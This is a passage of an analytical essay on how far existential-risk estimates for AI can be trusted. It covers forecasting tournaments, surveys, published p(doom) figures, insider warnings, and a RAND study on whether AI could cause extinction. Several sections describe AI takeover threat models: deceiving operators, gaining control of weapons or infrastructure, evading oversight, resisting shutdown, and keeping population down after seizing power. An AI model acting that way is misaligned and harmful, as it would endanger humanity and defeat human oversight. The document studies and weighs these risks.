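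Even when a person thinks a high-stakes theory is wrong, nearly all of the expected stakes can come from that theory. Chappell concluded that anyone arguing that the stakes are low must therefore show that the high-stakes theory is vanishingly unlikely, unless an equally credible theory implies equally high stakes in the opposite direction. He also said he gives vanishingly low credence to Pascalian muggers, so he was not defending every frightening story.

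Thorstad responded on 26 December that the time of perils hypothesis is implausible to begin with and that its supporters have not given enough evidence for it. He said the same of the claim that AI and engineered diseases pose a significant existential risk in the near term. He complained that longtermists, instead of supplying the evidence, give such claims a probability of about 1% and point out that 1% of an enormous number is still enormous. He calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit".

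His main argument is that anyone can make up claims with enormous stakes. One of his examples is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Claims about the far future often exclude one another, so most of them must be very improbable. At most 100 mutually exclusive futures can have a 1% chance each, and people can imagine many more than that.

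Thorstad adds that the time of perils hypothesis combines several claims. In the versions that produce the highest values, the risk is perhaps 10 to 20% this century, it falls within a few centuries, it falls by a factor of 10,000 or more, and it then stays low for a million years or longer. If, for illustration, each claim had a 10% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000. He also objects to using the gambit repeatedly. An argument that relies on a separate 1% chance at each of a dozen points has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of holding.

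In comments under Thorstad's post, Chappell objected that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works, and had used the 1% as an illustration for readers whose priors were close to his. He had been arguing against the inference from "probably false" to "unimportant". He added that the carol story is nowhere near as credible as the time of perils. Thorstad answered that his academic readers already know how expected value works, and that it would be more useful to discuss the claims he and Chappell disagree about.

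Chappell is right that a claim with a 10% chance of being true, though probably false, can still matter more than anything else in the calculation. Thorstad is right that a claim doesn't deserve a 1% probability merely because it is possible. Both accept that some claims deserve almost no credence and that others deserve attention although they are unlikely. They disagree about which kind the time of perils hypothesis is, and about who has to supply the argument. Thorstad thinks the default probability for such a specific claim is tiny, so its supporters have to argue for a higher one. Chappell thinks that whoever wants to change another person's mind has to give reasons, and that a sceptic's prior has no special authority.

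Chappell does give some reasons in "x-risk agnosticism". Humanity might spread across so many stars that no disaster could reach every settlement, or well-designed AI might become much better at preventing catastrophes than at causing them. He admits both possibilities are speculative. He also says that his range for the risk of existential catastrophe this century, 0.1 to 5%, consists of "basically made-up numbers", which is close to Thorstad's complaint.

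The expected length of humanity's future can be infinite even if no particular century has an absurdly low risk of extinction. If the risk in the Nth century is 1/N, so that it is 1 in 100 in the 100th century, the chance of lasting N centuries also shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Those chances add up without limit, so the expected length is infinite. A reader of Chappell's October post had argued that anyone who expects humanity to last for an enormous number of centuries must give a tiny chance of extinction to each distant century, which seemed just as overconfident as giving a tiny chance to the time of perils. The reader later withdrew the argument. The 1/N example shows that the assumptions can be less extreme than the reader thought, but it gives no evidence that the risk will in fact fall.

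For a threat to people now alive, much of this dispute drops away. A 1% chance of extinction in the next ten years would mean 82 million expected deaths, and nobody needs a theory about distant centuries to care about that. Thorstad's demand then applies to the 1% chance of extinction itself, so whoever proposes the figure should be able to explain why it is not 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion. (Some estimates may be too high because of how people produce them.)

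### Precaution and evidence

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting before the evidence is complete. In a well-known version, the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under this version, governments don't need near-certainty of a disaster before they act. But it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and because the measures must be cost-effective, governments still have to compare the expected loss with the price of the remedy.

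A stricter version forbids any activity until its supporters have proved it safe. This rule would have stopped the Large Hadron Collider, since no safety argument is certain to be free of mistakes. It can also forbid every option. Suppose a laboratory wants to study a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine. Nobody can prove that the virus will not escape or that people will be safe without the vaccine. The rule therefore forbids both the research and a ban on it, so people still have to compare the two risks.

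People tend to turn to the precautionary principle when they face *uncertainty*, where they cannot put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, rather than *risk*, where they can. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) applies this distinction to estimates of existential risk from AI. Many people dislike unknown odds. If they can win a prize by drawing a ball of the right colour, they would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. Someone with this preference might favour charities with well-measured benefits over efforts to prevent extinction, whose effects are much harder to measure. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the odds of extinction are already very uncertain, and that preparing for pandemics, for example, need not make them more so. They also consider the preference irrational, though some philosophers defend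 it.

When the evidence about a threat is poor, the best first step is often to gather more. Suppose researchers think there is a 1% chance that a threat will kill everyone unless people install a $100 billion safeguard, and a $1 billion study would settle whether the threat is genuine. Doing the study first would cost $2 billion on average, because people would spend $1 billion on the study and have a 1% chance of needing the safeguard. That is $98 billion less than installing the safeguard immediately.

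Studying the threat first is worthwhile only if the disaster does not strike before the study ends. At $5 million a life, the deaths of everyone alive would be a loss of $41,000 trillion. If the threat is genuine and has more than about a 1 in 4,000 chance of striking before the study ends, the expected loss from waiting exceeds the $98 billion saved, and people should install the safeguard first.

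Waiting for more evidence is safest when people control the danger. Laboratories can put off building mirror bacteria while researchers study their chemistry, and a postponed experiment can't kill anyone. Waiting doesn't delay an asteroid, but one is very unlikely to arrive during a ten-year search, and the search may give decades of warning. Waiting is hardest when several companies or countries are competing to develop a risky technology, because if one stops to gather evidence, the others can carry on.

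## How far can estimates of extinction risk be trusted?

A calculation of expected deaths is no more reliable than the probability used in it. For asteroids, that probability is based on the geological record and tracked orbits, but for AI and engineered diseases it is based mostly on judgement. Published estimates of the risk from AI range from less than one in a million to 99.99%.

### Why poorly understood threats look large

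Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argues in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that we should expect people to worry most about the threats they find hardest to analyse. Ord's estimates fit this pattern. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He calls the case for AI risk "the most speculative case for a major risk" in his book.

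Garfinkel's explanation doesn't require anyone to have made a mistake. Suppose a few dangers each sound at first as though they might well end humanity, and a reasonable person gives each a 10% chance of being a major threat. If people could study them all thoroughly, they would find that about nine in ten are not major threats. They can study climate change fairly well, because they have tested models, records of past temperatures and precise concepts such as sea level. For misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend), Garfinkel thinks they have mainly abstract arguments, rough analogies, present systems that may differ greatly from future ones, and a single precedent in the evolution of human intelligence. Estimates for climate change therefore fall, while estimates for AI stay close to where they began.

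His illustration uses two slot machines. Each machine either always pays or never pays, and a gambler gives each a 10% chance of being the paying kind. She can't see what a machine has paid when she pulls the lever, but she can do some research. The first machine has a model number, so she can ring the manufacturer, while the second has no markings at all. Before she rings, her expected credence in the first machine after the call is

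0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1,

exactly what it is now. Research does not lower her credence on average. But nine times out of ten it lowers it to zero, and the second machine is still at 10%, so she should play the second machine.

A commenter objected that a gambler with enough machines would eventually find one that certainly pays, and could then forget about the unmarked one. Garfinkel answered that very few dangers look this serious at first, and tentatively listed six: nuclear war, misaligned AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change, and overpopulation with resource depletion. If people could find out whether five of the six were major threats, and each had a 10% chance of being one, the chance that none of the five was would be 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the unresolved danger would remain the greatest worry more often than not.

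Thorstad calls the same pattern a "regression to the inscrutable". As evidence lowers the estimates for threats that people can examine, they become more concerned about threats they can't. He considers this a reason to distrust the estimates. Garfinkel thinks it can still be rational to fear such threats more, because someone who has nearly ruled out one danger but can't rule out another should worry more about the second. This holds even if better-informed people later conclude that the worry was excessive.

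The two views are compatible, because Garfinkel's argument depends on whether the initial 10% estimate was reasonable. When people can investigate a threat, a bad first estimate does little lasting harm. A gambler who started at 10% and one who started at 0.1% will agree once the manufacturer answers their questions. But they will keep disagreeing about the unmarked machine by a factor of a hundred, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

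Another commenter thought 10% far too high for a first reaction of "hm, maybe". Many ideas provoke that reaction, and the commenter expected to become unworried about 99% of them, with a remaining credence of 1% in each. Even if the other 1% proved certain to kill everyone, the first impression would deserve only

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.02,

or 2%. The commenter added that 10% could be fair if many people had thought hard about a threat and were still worried. Garfinkel replied that he meant only the most plausible handful of threats, and that he would start below 1% for something like the collapse of honeybee populations. A third commenter went the other way and suggested that 50% might be a reasonable starting point for any technology more powerful than humans. These three people would differ by a factor of 25 before they had looked at any detailed evidence.

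### The 2022 tournament

The largest attempt to improve on first impressions was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results. The tournament brought together 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win money for persuading others. "Extinction" included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

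The median specialist gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute give these medians for extinction caused by AI:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
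| AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters estimated a 0.074% chance of extinction by 2100 from nuclear war and a 0.01% chance from engineered diseases, which makes nuclear war about seven times as likely. Ord estimated that engineered diseases are 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Careful people therefore disagree about which threats are largest as well as how large they are.

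Four months of argument changed few participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this is easier to explain if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views than if they patiently weighed clues about the distant future, since a wrong answer would embarrass nobody for decades. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Those believers also overestimated how worried other people were.

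Participants who commented on the results offered more mundane explanations for the disagreement. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies to a forecast and forgetting the details in the meantime. Each team had about a dozen mostly anonymous members who exchanged written comments, and another participant had wished for calls in which people could examine each other's assumptions. A better format might have produced more agreement, so the tournament does not prove that the disagreement cannot be resolved.

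People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and disease, which suggests that general temperament affects the estimates. The evidence about nuclear winter has little to do with the evidence about machine intelligence, so someone who judged each threat only on its own evidence would have no obvious reason to rate both as high risks. The link could come from a general view of how fragile civilisation is, or from a general readiness to accept alarming arguments.

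It was difficult to pay participants for accuracy, because nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the best fifth of AI specialists gave 0.24%. Both figures are far below their groups' medians. Hadshar and the institute warn against relying on these results, because nobody knows whether people who predict opinions well also predict distant events well. The superforecasters may have done well because they are a small community whose members know each other's views, and the top fifth of the specialists was only five people.

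The specialists were also not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. The movement tries to find the ways of doing the most good and has made AI risk one of its priorities. Half the specialists dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter suggested that specialists willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are probably more open to unorthodox ideas than their colleagues.

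After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The comparison is rough because the first figure in each pair covers only extinction caused by AI, while the second covers extinction from any cause. Still, the specialists' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times afterwards, so most of the disagreement was evidently about what AGI would do rather than whether it would arrive.

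### Percentages, odds and other influences on the answer

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then showed people from the same sample examples of improbable events, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for their estimates as "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower.

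Switching from percentages to odds gives people no new information about AI, so at least one set of answers must be very wrong. By the previous section's test, a $1 billion programme that halved the risk from AI would be one of the best bargains in history if that risk is 2%, but not worth the money if it is 1 in 30 million.

titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain estimate to drift towards whatever number a person has just seen or is used to. People meet odds mostly in lotteries and percentages mostly in ordinary situations, where the answer is somewhere between 1 and 99. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which of the two mattered more. Its lower answers are not obviously the better ones either. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction from all causes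 is about fifteen times smaller than Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets alone.

An employee of the institute expected wording to affect specialists and superforecasters less than the public, because specialists had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. It probably does, but an effect a thousand times weaker could still change an estimate several hundredfold.

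Modesty can also inflate an estimate. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. He thinks being 99% sure that there won't be one would be overconfident, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high. He has treated ignorance about an event as a reason to think it fairly likely, although people are ignorant about many things that almost never happen.

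Estimates can just as easily be too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump an even chance of surviving each one, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. But a candidate who survives the first stage has shown a strength that will help him in the rest. If Trump's chance had been 50% at the first stage and 90% at each of the other five, his overall chance would have been about 30%. Breaking an extinction scenario into many steps can produce a very low estimate in the same way.

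Even plentiful data may not make an estimate much more reliable. titotal took a statistical pattern that researchers had found in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extended it to an attack that kills everyone. This gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction in 50 years, which titotal advises against taking seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the extension covers seven more. If the trend curved down very slightly, the estimate would be at least a thousand times smaller.

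For AI, there isn't even a trend to extrapolate. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reviews the kinds of past events that forecasters have used as a guide, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of them helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. Forecasters can still reason about the question, but they cannot estimate the risk by counting similar cases, as an insurer does.

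When people have no data, they look at each other's estimates. If a respected researcher guesses 5% for a new threat, others may adjust only slightly from that figure, until 5% looks like the moderate consensus. titotal thinks a first guess of 0.1% might have become the consensus just as easily. Fifty estimates based on one guess contain little more information than the guess itself.

A survey can also measure the median opinion precisely even when opinions vary widely. Commenters on the tournament noted that the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median estimate of total extinction risk spanned only about a factor of two. That interval describes how far the median might shift with a different sample of superforecasters, not how closely the forecasters agree. As an example of wide disagreement, titotal cites AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction in the next five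 years, which ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

### How the forecasts have fared

By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Superforecasters and specialists had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability and the specialists 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

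That is a reason to give the superforecasters less weight on how fast AI will improve. It matters less for their estimate of extinction, because they had already answered the question about AGI. If the median superforecaster had been certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, the estimate would have risen to about 1%, still half of what the AI specialists gave without that assumption.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate. Both did much better than the public, but neither beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend. For instance, both were too optimistic about climate technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was. The institute also found no correlation between short-run accuracy and worry about extinction, so accuracy has not yet shown whose extinction estimates to believe.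 More questions resolve in 2030, including whether AGI exists by then, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's views on when AGI will arrive, and its first updated forecasts of how AI will affect society by 2040, which the institute first asked about in the summer of 2025. Repeating a question can show whether people change their minds as AI improves, which a single four-month tournament could not.

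Questions about other people's judgements can also mislead, because readers can easily mistake a forecast of what a panel will conclude for a forecast of what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel after titotal and others found an error in how it had handled such a question, according to commenters on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### Surveys of AI researchers and published p(doom) figures

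The research group AI Impacts has surveyed far more AI researchers than took part in the tournament, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The figures people usually quote come from the 2023 round, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reports that a question limited to the next 100 years also produced 5%. The researchers may have thought that nearly all the risk falls within a century, or many of them may have used 5% to mean "unlikely, but not negligible".

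Depending on the question's wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of the respondents gave extinction or severe disempowerment a chance of more than 10%. These answers can't be read as estimates of extinction, because a world in which billions of people live on as dependants of machines that take every important decision would also count as severe disempowerment.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey in light of effective altruism's influence on the debate. Critics quoted there say that focusing too much on speculative scenarios distracts people from harms that AI already does, for example to privacy and to workers. That objection is about priorities, and it would apply equally whether the true figure were 5% or 0.05%. The survey does show that worry about extreme outcomes is common among people who publish AI research, not just within a small movement,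 but it doesn't show that these researchers can reliably estimate the probability.

Individuals have also published figures, usually as their p(doom), meaning their credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists several and notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. This table lists them alongside three more clearly defined estimates.

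| Source | Estimate | What it is an estimate of |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 3% | The same |
| Toby Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI by about 2120 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | p(doom) |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A "catastrophic outcome" |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | p(doom) |
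| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | p(doom) |

Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, gives no number but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The lowest estimate that Hadshar and the institute cite, 0.0005% by 2120, comes from a forecaster named Fodor. Yampolskiy's near-certainty depends on an argument that superintelligent machines could not be controlled. The other estimates are further apart than they look. If Amodei counts a disaster that kills a billion people and Ord doesn't, they could give the same number and still disagree deeply about extinction.

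Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities, as he has, is "really just making a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling. An expert's guess can still be worth hearing, but the difference between Hinton's 10% and his 20% carries no information.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Coxon wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself, and "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by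 the end of the decade, and that executives express more fear in private than to the press.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next ten years at more than 10%. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps within a few years, and that senior staff are generally the most concerned.

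The three statements differ, though they are often reported as one. Coxon gave a date and no probability. Hubinger gave a probability over a longer period, and Maxwell notes that he considers the risk from existing models low. Marks included outcomes other than extinction. Hubinger's figure is the most definite. It is at least nine times the 1.1% that the tournament's median AI specialist gave in 2022 for extinction from AI by 2050, and it is for a date fourteen years earlier. Part of the difference may be because AI has improved faster than those specialists expected, and part may be because different people were asked.

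The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, answered two days later in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), a response to a television interview in which Coxon said that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus defends Coxon against attacks on his character and accepts that he is well placed to report what people at the two companies think. He sees less reason to believe that those people know much about the world beyond their technical work. Marcus argues that even a superintelligent machine that wanted to destroy humanity would need some way to do it, and he has never seen any of them give a sophisticated explanation of how it would kill every last person.

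His headline, which ends "by 2030", is easier to defend than a denial of Hubinger's claim. If the risk were 10% over ten years and the same in each year, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be about 4%. If most of the danger came from systems that do not exist yet, that chance would be lower still. Someone could therefore agree with Hubinger and still be more than 95% confident that AI will not kill everyone by 2030.

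In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off a panic, since philosophers and scientists had been making the same claims for years. He complains that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best and barely asked where their claims came from. He thinks the real counter-argument concerns the framing rather than the probabilities. In his view, the industry has used a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and a flattering picture of its own genius, to persuade people that it is building something dangerously powerful.

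Ball may be right about why so many people believed the warning, but that doesn't settle whether it is true, because companies can exaggerate a real danger. His explanation is a good reason to give less weight to the mere fact that insiders are afraid. He also acknowledges that Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Hinton calls all such figures guesses, so this is a mild endorsement.

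### Inside knowledge, selection and money

Insiders at AI companies have used models the public has not seen, and they know how quickly those models are improving and how well attempts to control them are going. For that reason, VandeHei and Allen, who had talked to dozens of these insiders over several months, think it would be reckless not to take them seriously, but also call their warnings vague and impossible to check.

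This knowledge covers only part of the question. For AI to kill everyone, somebody has to build a capable enough system, its developers have to fail to control it, and it has to reach and kill people in every part of the world. Hubinger's expertise is directly relevant to control, but a specialist in epidemics or food supply may know more than he does about whether an attack could leave no survivors.

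Selection weakens the testimony further, since many people go to work on AI safety because they are already worried about AI. Nobody knows the real percentages, but suppose for illustration that 90% of such researchers would be worried if the threat were genuine, and 70% would be worried even if it were not. A listener who thought the threat 5% likely to be genuine should then raise that estimate to only about 6% on hearing that one of them is worried. If only 10% would be worried about a threat that wasn't genuine, the listener should raise it to about 32%.

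It would help to know whether people grow more worried after they join, but Marks's remark that senior staff are the most concerned isn't enough to show that they do. Senior staff may be more worried because they see more, or they may have been more worried from the start, if the company's earliest recruits were also its most committed. Selection can also make the staff seem calmer than the whole group of people who have seen the evidence, because those who consider the work too dangerous may refuse to do it, or leave as Coxon did.

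Critics also suspect a commercial motive. VandeHei and Allen report the charge that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would favour established companies. Marcus complains that a decade of talk about doom has made the AI companies richer and more powerful because investors hear it as a promise. Both effects are plausible, but they don't explain these particular statements well. Coxon gave up his job and accused his employer of irresponsibility, and Hubinger said publicly that his company lacked a plan for the central problem. A company advertising its products would probably choose a different message.

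Their sincerity answers only the charge of hype. Paul Ehrlich seems to have been sincere about famine, and he was wrong.

People who disagree this much about a risk can sometimes still agree on what to do about it. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different threats. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, although the specialists put the risk at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%. People with such different estimates can agree that the risk deserves more study, but they are less likely to agree on halting the technology, because the sacrifice would be large enough for the difference to matter.

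Outsiders have little way to check Hubinger's 10% estimate, because there is no calculation behind it. His statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is more useful. Other researchers can ask the company what it has tried, examine any plan it later produces, and say where that plan would fail.

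## Could intelligent machines kill everyone if they tried?

To cause human extinction, a machine, like a war or a plague, would have to reach people everywhere and leave too few survivors to recover. In a study published in May 2025, RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon set aside whether an AI would ever try to do this and asked only whether it could succeed.

Vermeer, who proposed the study, explains their approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this by finding one sound counterexample. Scenarios in which society collapsed but some people survived did not count.

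### Three routes to extinction

The researchers worked out what an AI could do with each of three dangers that people often call existential: nuclear war, disease and global warming.

Vermeer expects that some people would survive even if an AI launched every nuclear warhead in the world. There are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland, and even the worst choice of targets would produce less ash than the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways the researchers thought AI might bring about a nuclear attack: a government could give it a part in the decision, it could deceive the people who decide, or it could gain control without permission. The conclusion is the same in all three cases because the size of the arsenal limits the damage.

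The researchers were less certain about disease. They could not determine whether a pandemic that an AI designed and spread would be a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out. Vermeer goes slightly further in his article, calling it a plausible threat. He thinks such an attack could in principle kill nearly everyone it reached. The main limit is that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them.

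Unlike a drought or an eruption, a deliberate attacker can search for survivors. In the earlier example of 800 scattered groups, each with a 99% chance of dying out, there was about a 1 in 3,000 chance that all of them would. If an attacker raised each group's chance of dying out to 99.9%, extinction would be 45% likely, and at 99.99% it would be 92% likely. But to reach 99.99%, the attacker would have to fail against only one group in 10,000 on average, even with some groups on remote islands and in polar settlements.

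Ordinary climate change also failed the test, because people could move towards the poles. But the researchers found that someone could deliberately cause far more warming than carbon dioxide would, enough to make the whole Earth uninhabitable. They called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they said AI's role in it was unclear. The attacker would need enormous industrial capacity and would have to hide its purpose from international monitors. A government could attempt the same thing without AI, so the scenario is better evidence that deliberate warming could cause extinction than that AI would make it happen.

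The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a danger that nobody can rule out, like the engineered pandemic, is not enough. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and still regard AI as a speculative extinction threat.

Each of the three verdicts also covers only one method. The researchers acknowledged that a capable attacker would probably combine methods, so that no single one had to be almost perfect. Any survivors of such an attack would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

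### Four things an AI would need

The researchers concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they would help it and not notice what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

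Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps without intending to.

The last condition is especially hard to meet. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, which people supply. The researchers expected this infrastructure to shut down once a pandemic had killed enough people, so an AI that attacked too early would disable itself while many people were still alive. It would have to wait until machines could run power stations, mines and chip factories by themselves, and people would notice such an economy developing.

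A separate RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". That many robots could give an AI physical control, but to replace human maintainers they would also have to repair one another and everything they depend on. The paper predicts that robots will do more good than harm in most settings, and recommends applying existing security practices to them properly.

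The first condition is more doubtful. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but he and his colleagues examined only three. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans into five groups. In four, a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself intends the killing, and in the fifth nobody does. People have wiped out many species without meaning to, often by taking over their habitat, and a machine economy that expanded without regard for people might wipe us out in the same way. Vermeer and his colleagues argued that warming on a lethal scale could not be unintentional because the attacker would have to hide it, but that argument holds only while people can still stop the warming.

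Vermeer opposes halting AI development, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve disease surveillance and fund AI safety research. Most of these measures would also help against human attackers. His case against a halt is weaker than his case for these measures, because the study does not estimate the probability of extinction. A 1 in 1,000 chance would justify giving up a thousand times as much as a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, so whether the benefits of AI justify the risk depends heavily on that probability.

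### What if the machines were already in control?

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to human survival, objected that the study had used the wrong test. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and was followed by the surrender of the Netherlands, a country of 9 million. An AI might take control in a similar way, through manipulation, or by hiring people to do what it needed, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory also saw no reason why an AI much more intelligent than the researchers would limit itself to the three methods they had examined.

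The Observatory is right that an AI would not have to kill everyone in a single attack. If an AI ruled permanently and kept births at half the number needed to replace each generation, the population would fall from 8.2 billion to below 5,000 in 21 generations, or roughly 600 years. The AI would not need a weapon, and it could correct any failures along the way.

But the objection assumes the hardest step, which is gaining complete and permanent control over humanity. An AI with that control could, by definition, do whatever it liked, but the objection doesn't explain how it would gain control or how likely it is to succeed. The Dutch surrendered to a state that had an army in their country and officials to run an occupation, and even that occupation lasted only five years. A conquered humanity would have no allies elsewhere to liberate it, which supports the Observatory's case, but an AI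 would also have to start without an army.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish intelligence from the things that turn it into power, such as resources, authority and the ability to coordinate. Two copies of the same model can pose very different dangers if one only answers questions and the other can make payments for a bank. Formal limits do not always hold, however, because a system may have more technical access than its operators meant to give it, or it may influence someone who has the authority it lacks.

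According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that existing AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, in ways that resemble what people fear.

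People cannot list everything a superior intelligence might think of, so the study's three cases cannot prove that humanity is safe. But nobody can estimate how deadly an unknown method would be, so the possibility of such methods makes a low estimate of the risk less certain without justifying a high one.

### From the first failure to a permanent outcome

Sienicki and Sienicki's "pathway-and-barrier approach" is a way to examine the steps that such arguments tend to skip. A researcher describes a route to catastrophe as a series of steps, then asks what evidence there is for each step and what could block it. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. An AI deceiving its testers in a laboratory is evidence about how a disaster might start, but not about whether humanity could recover from it.

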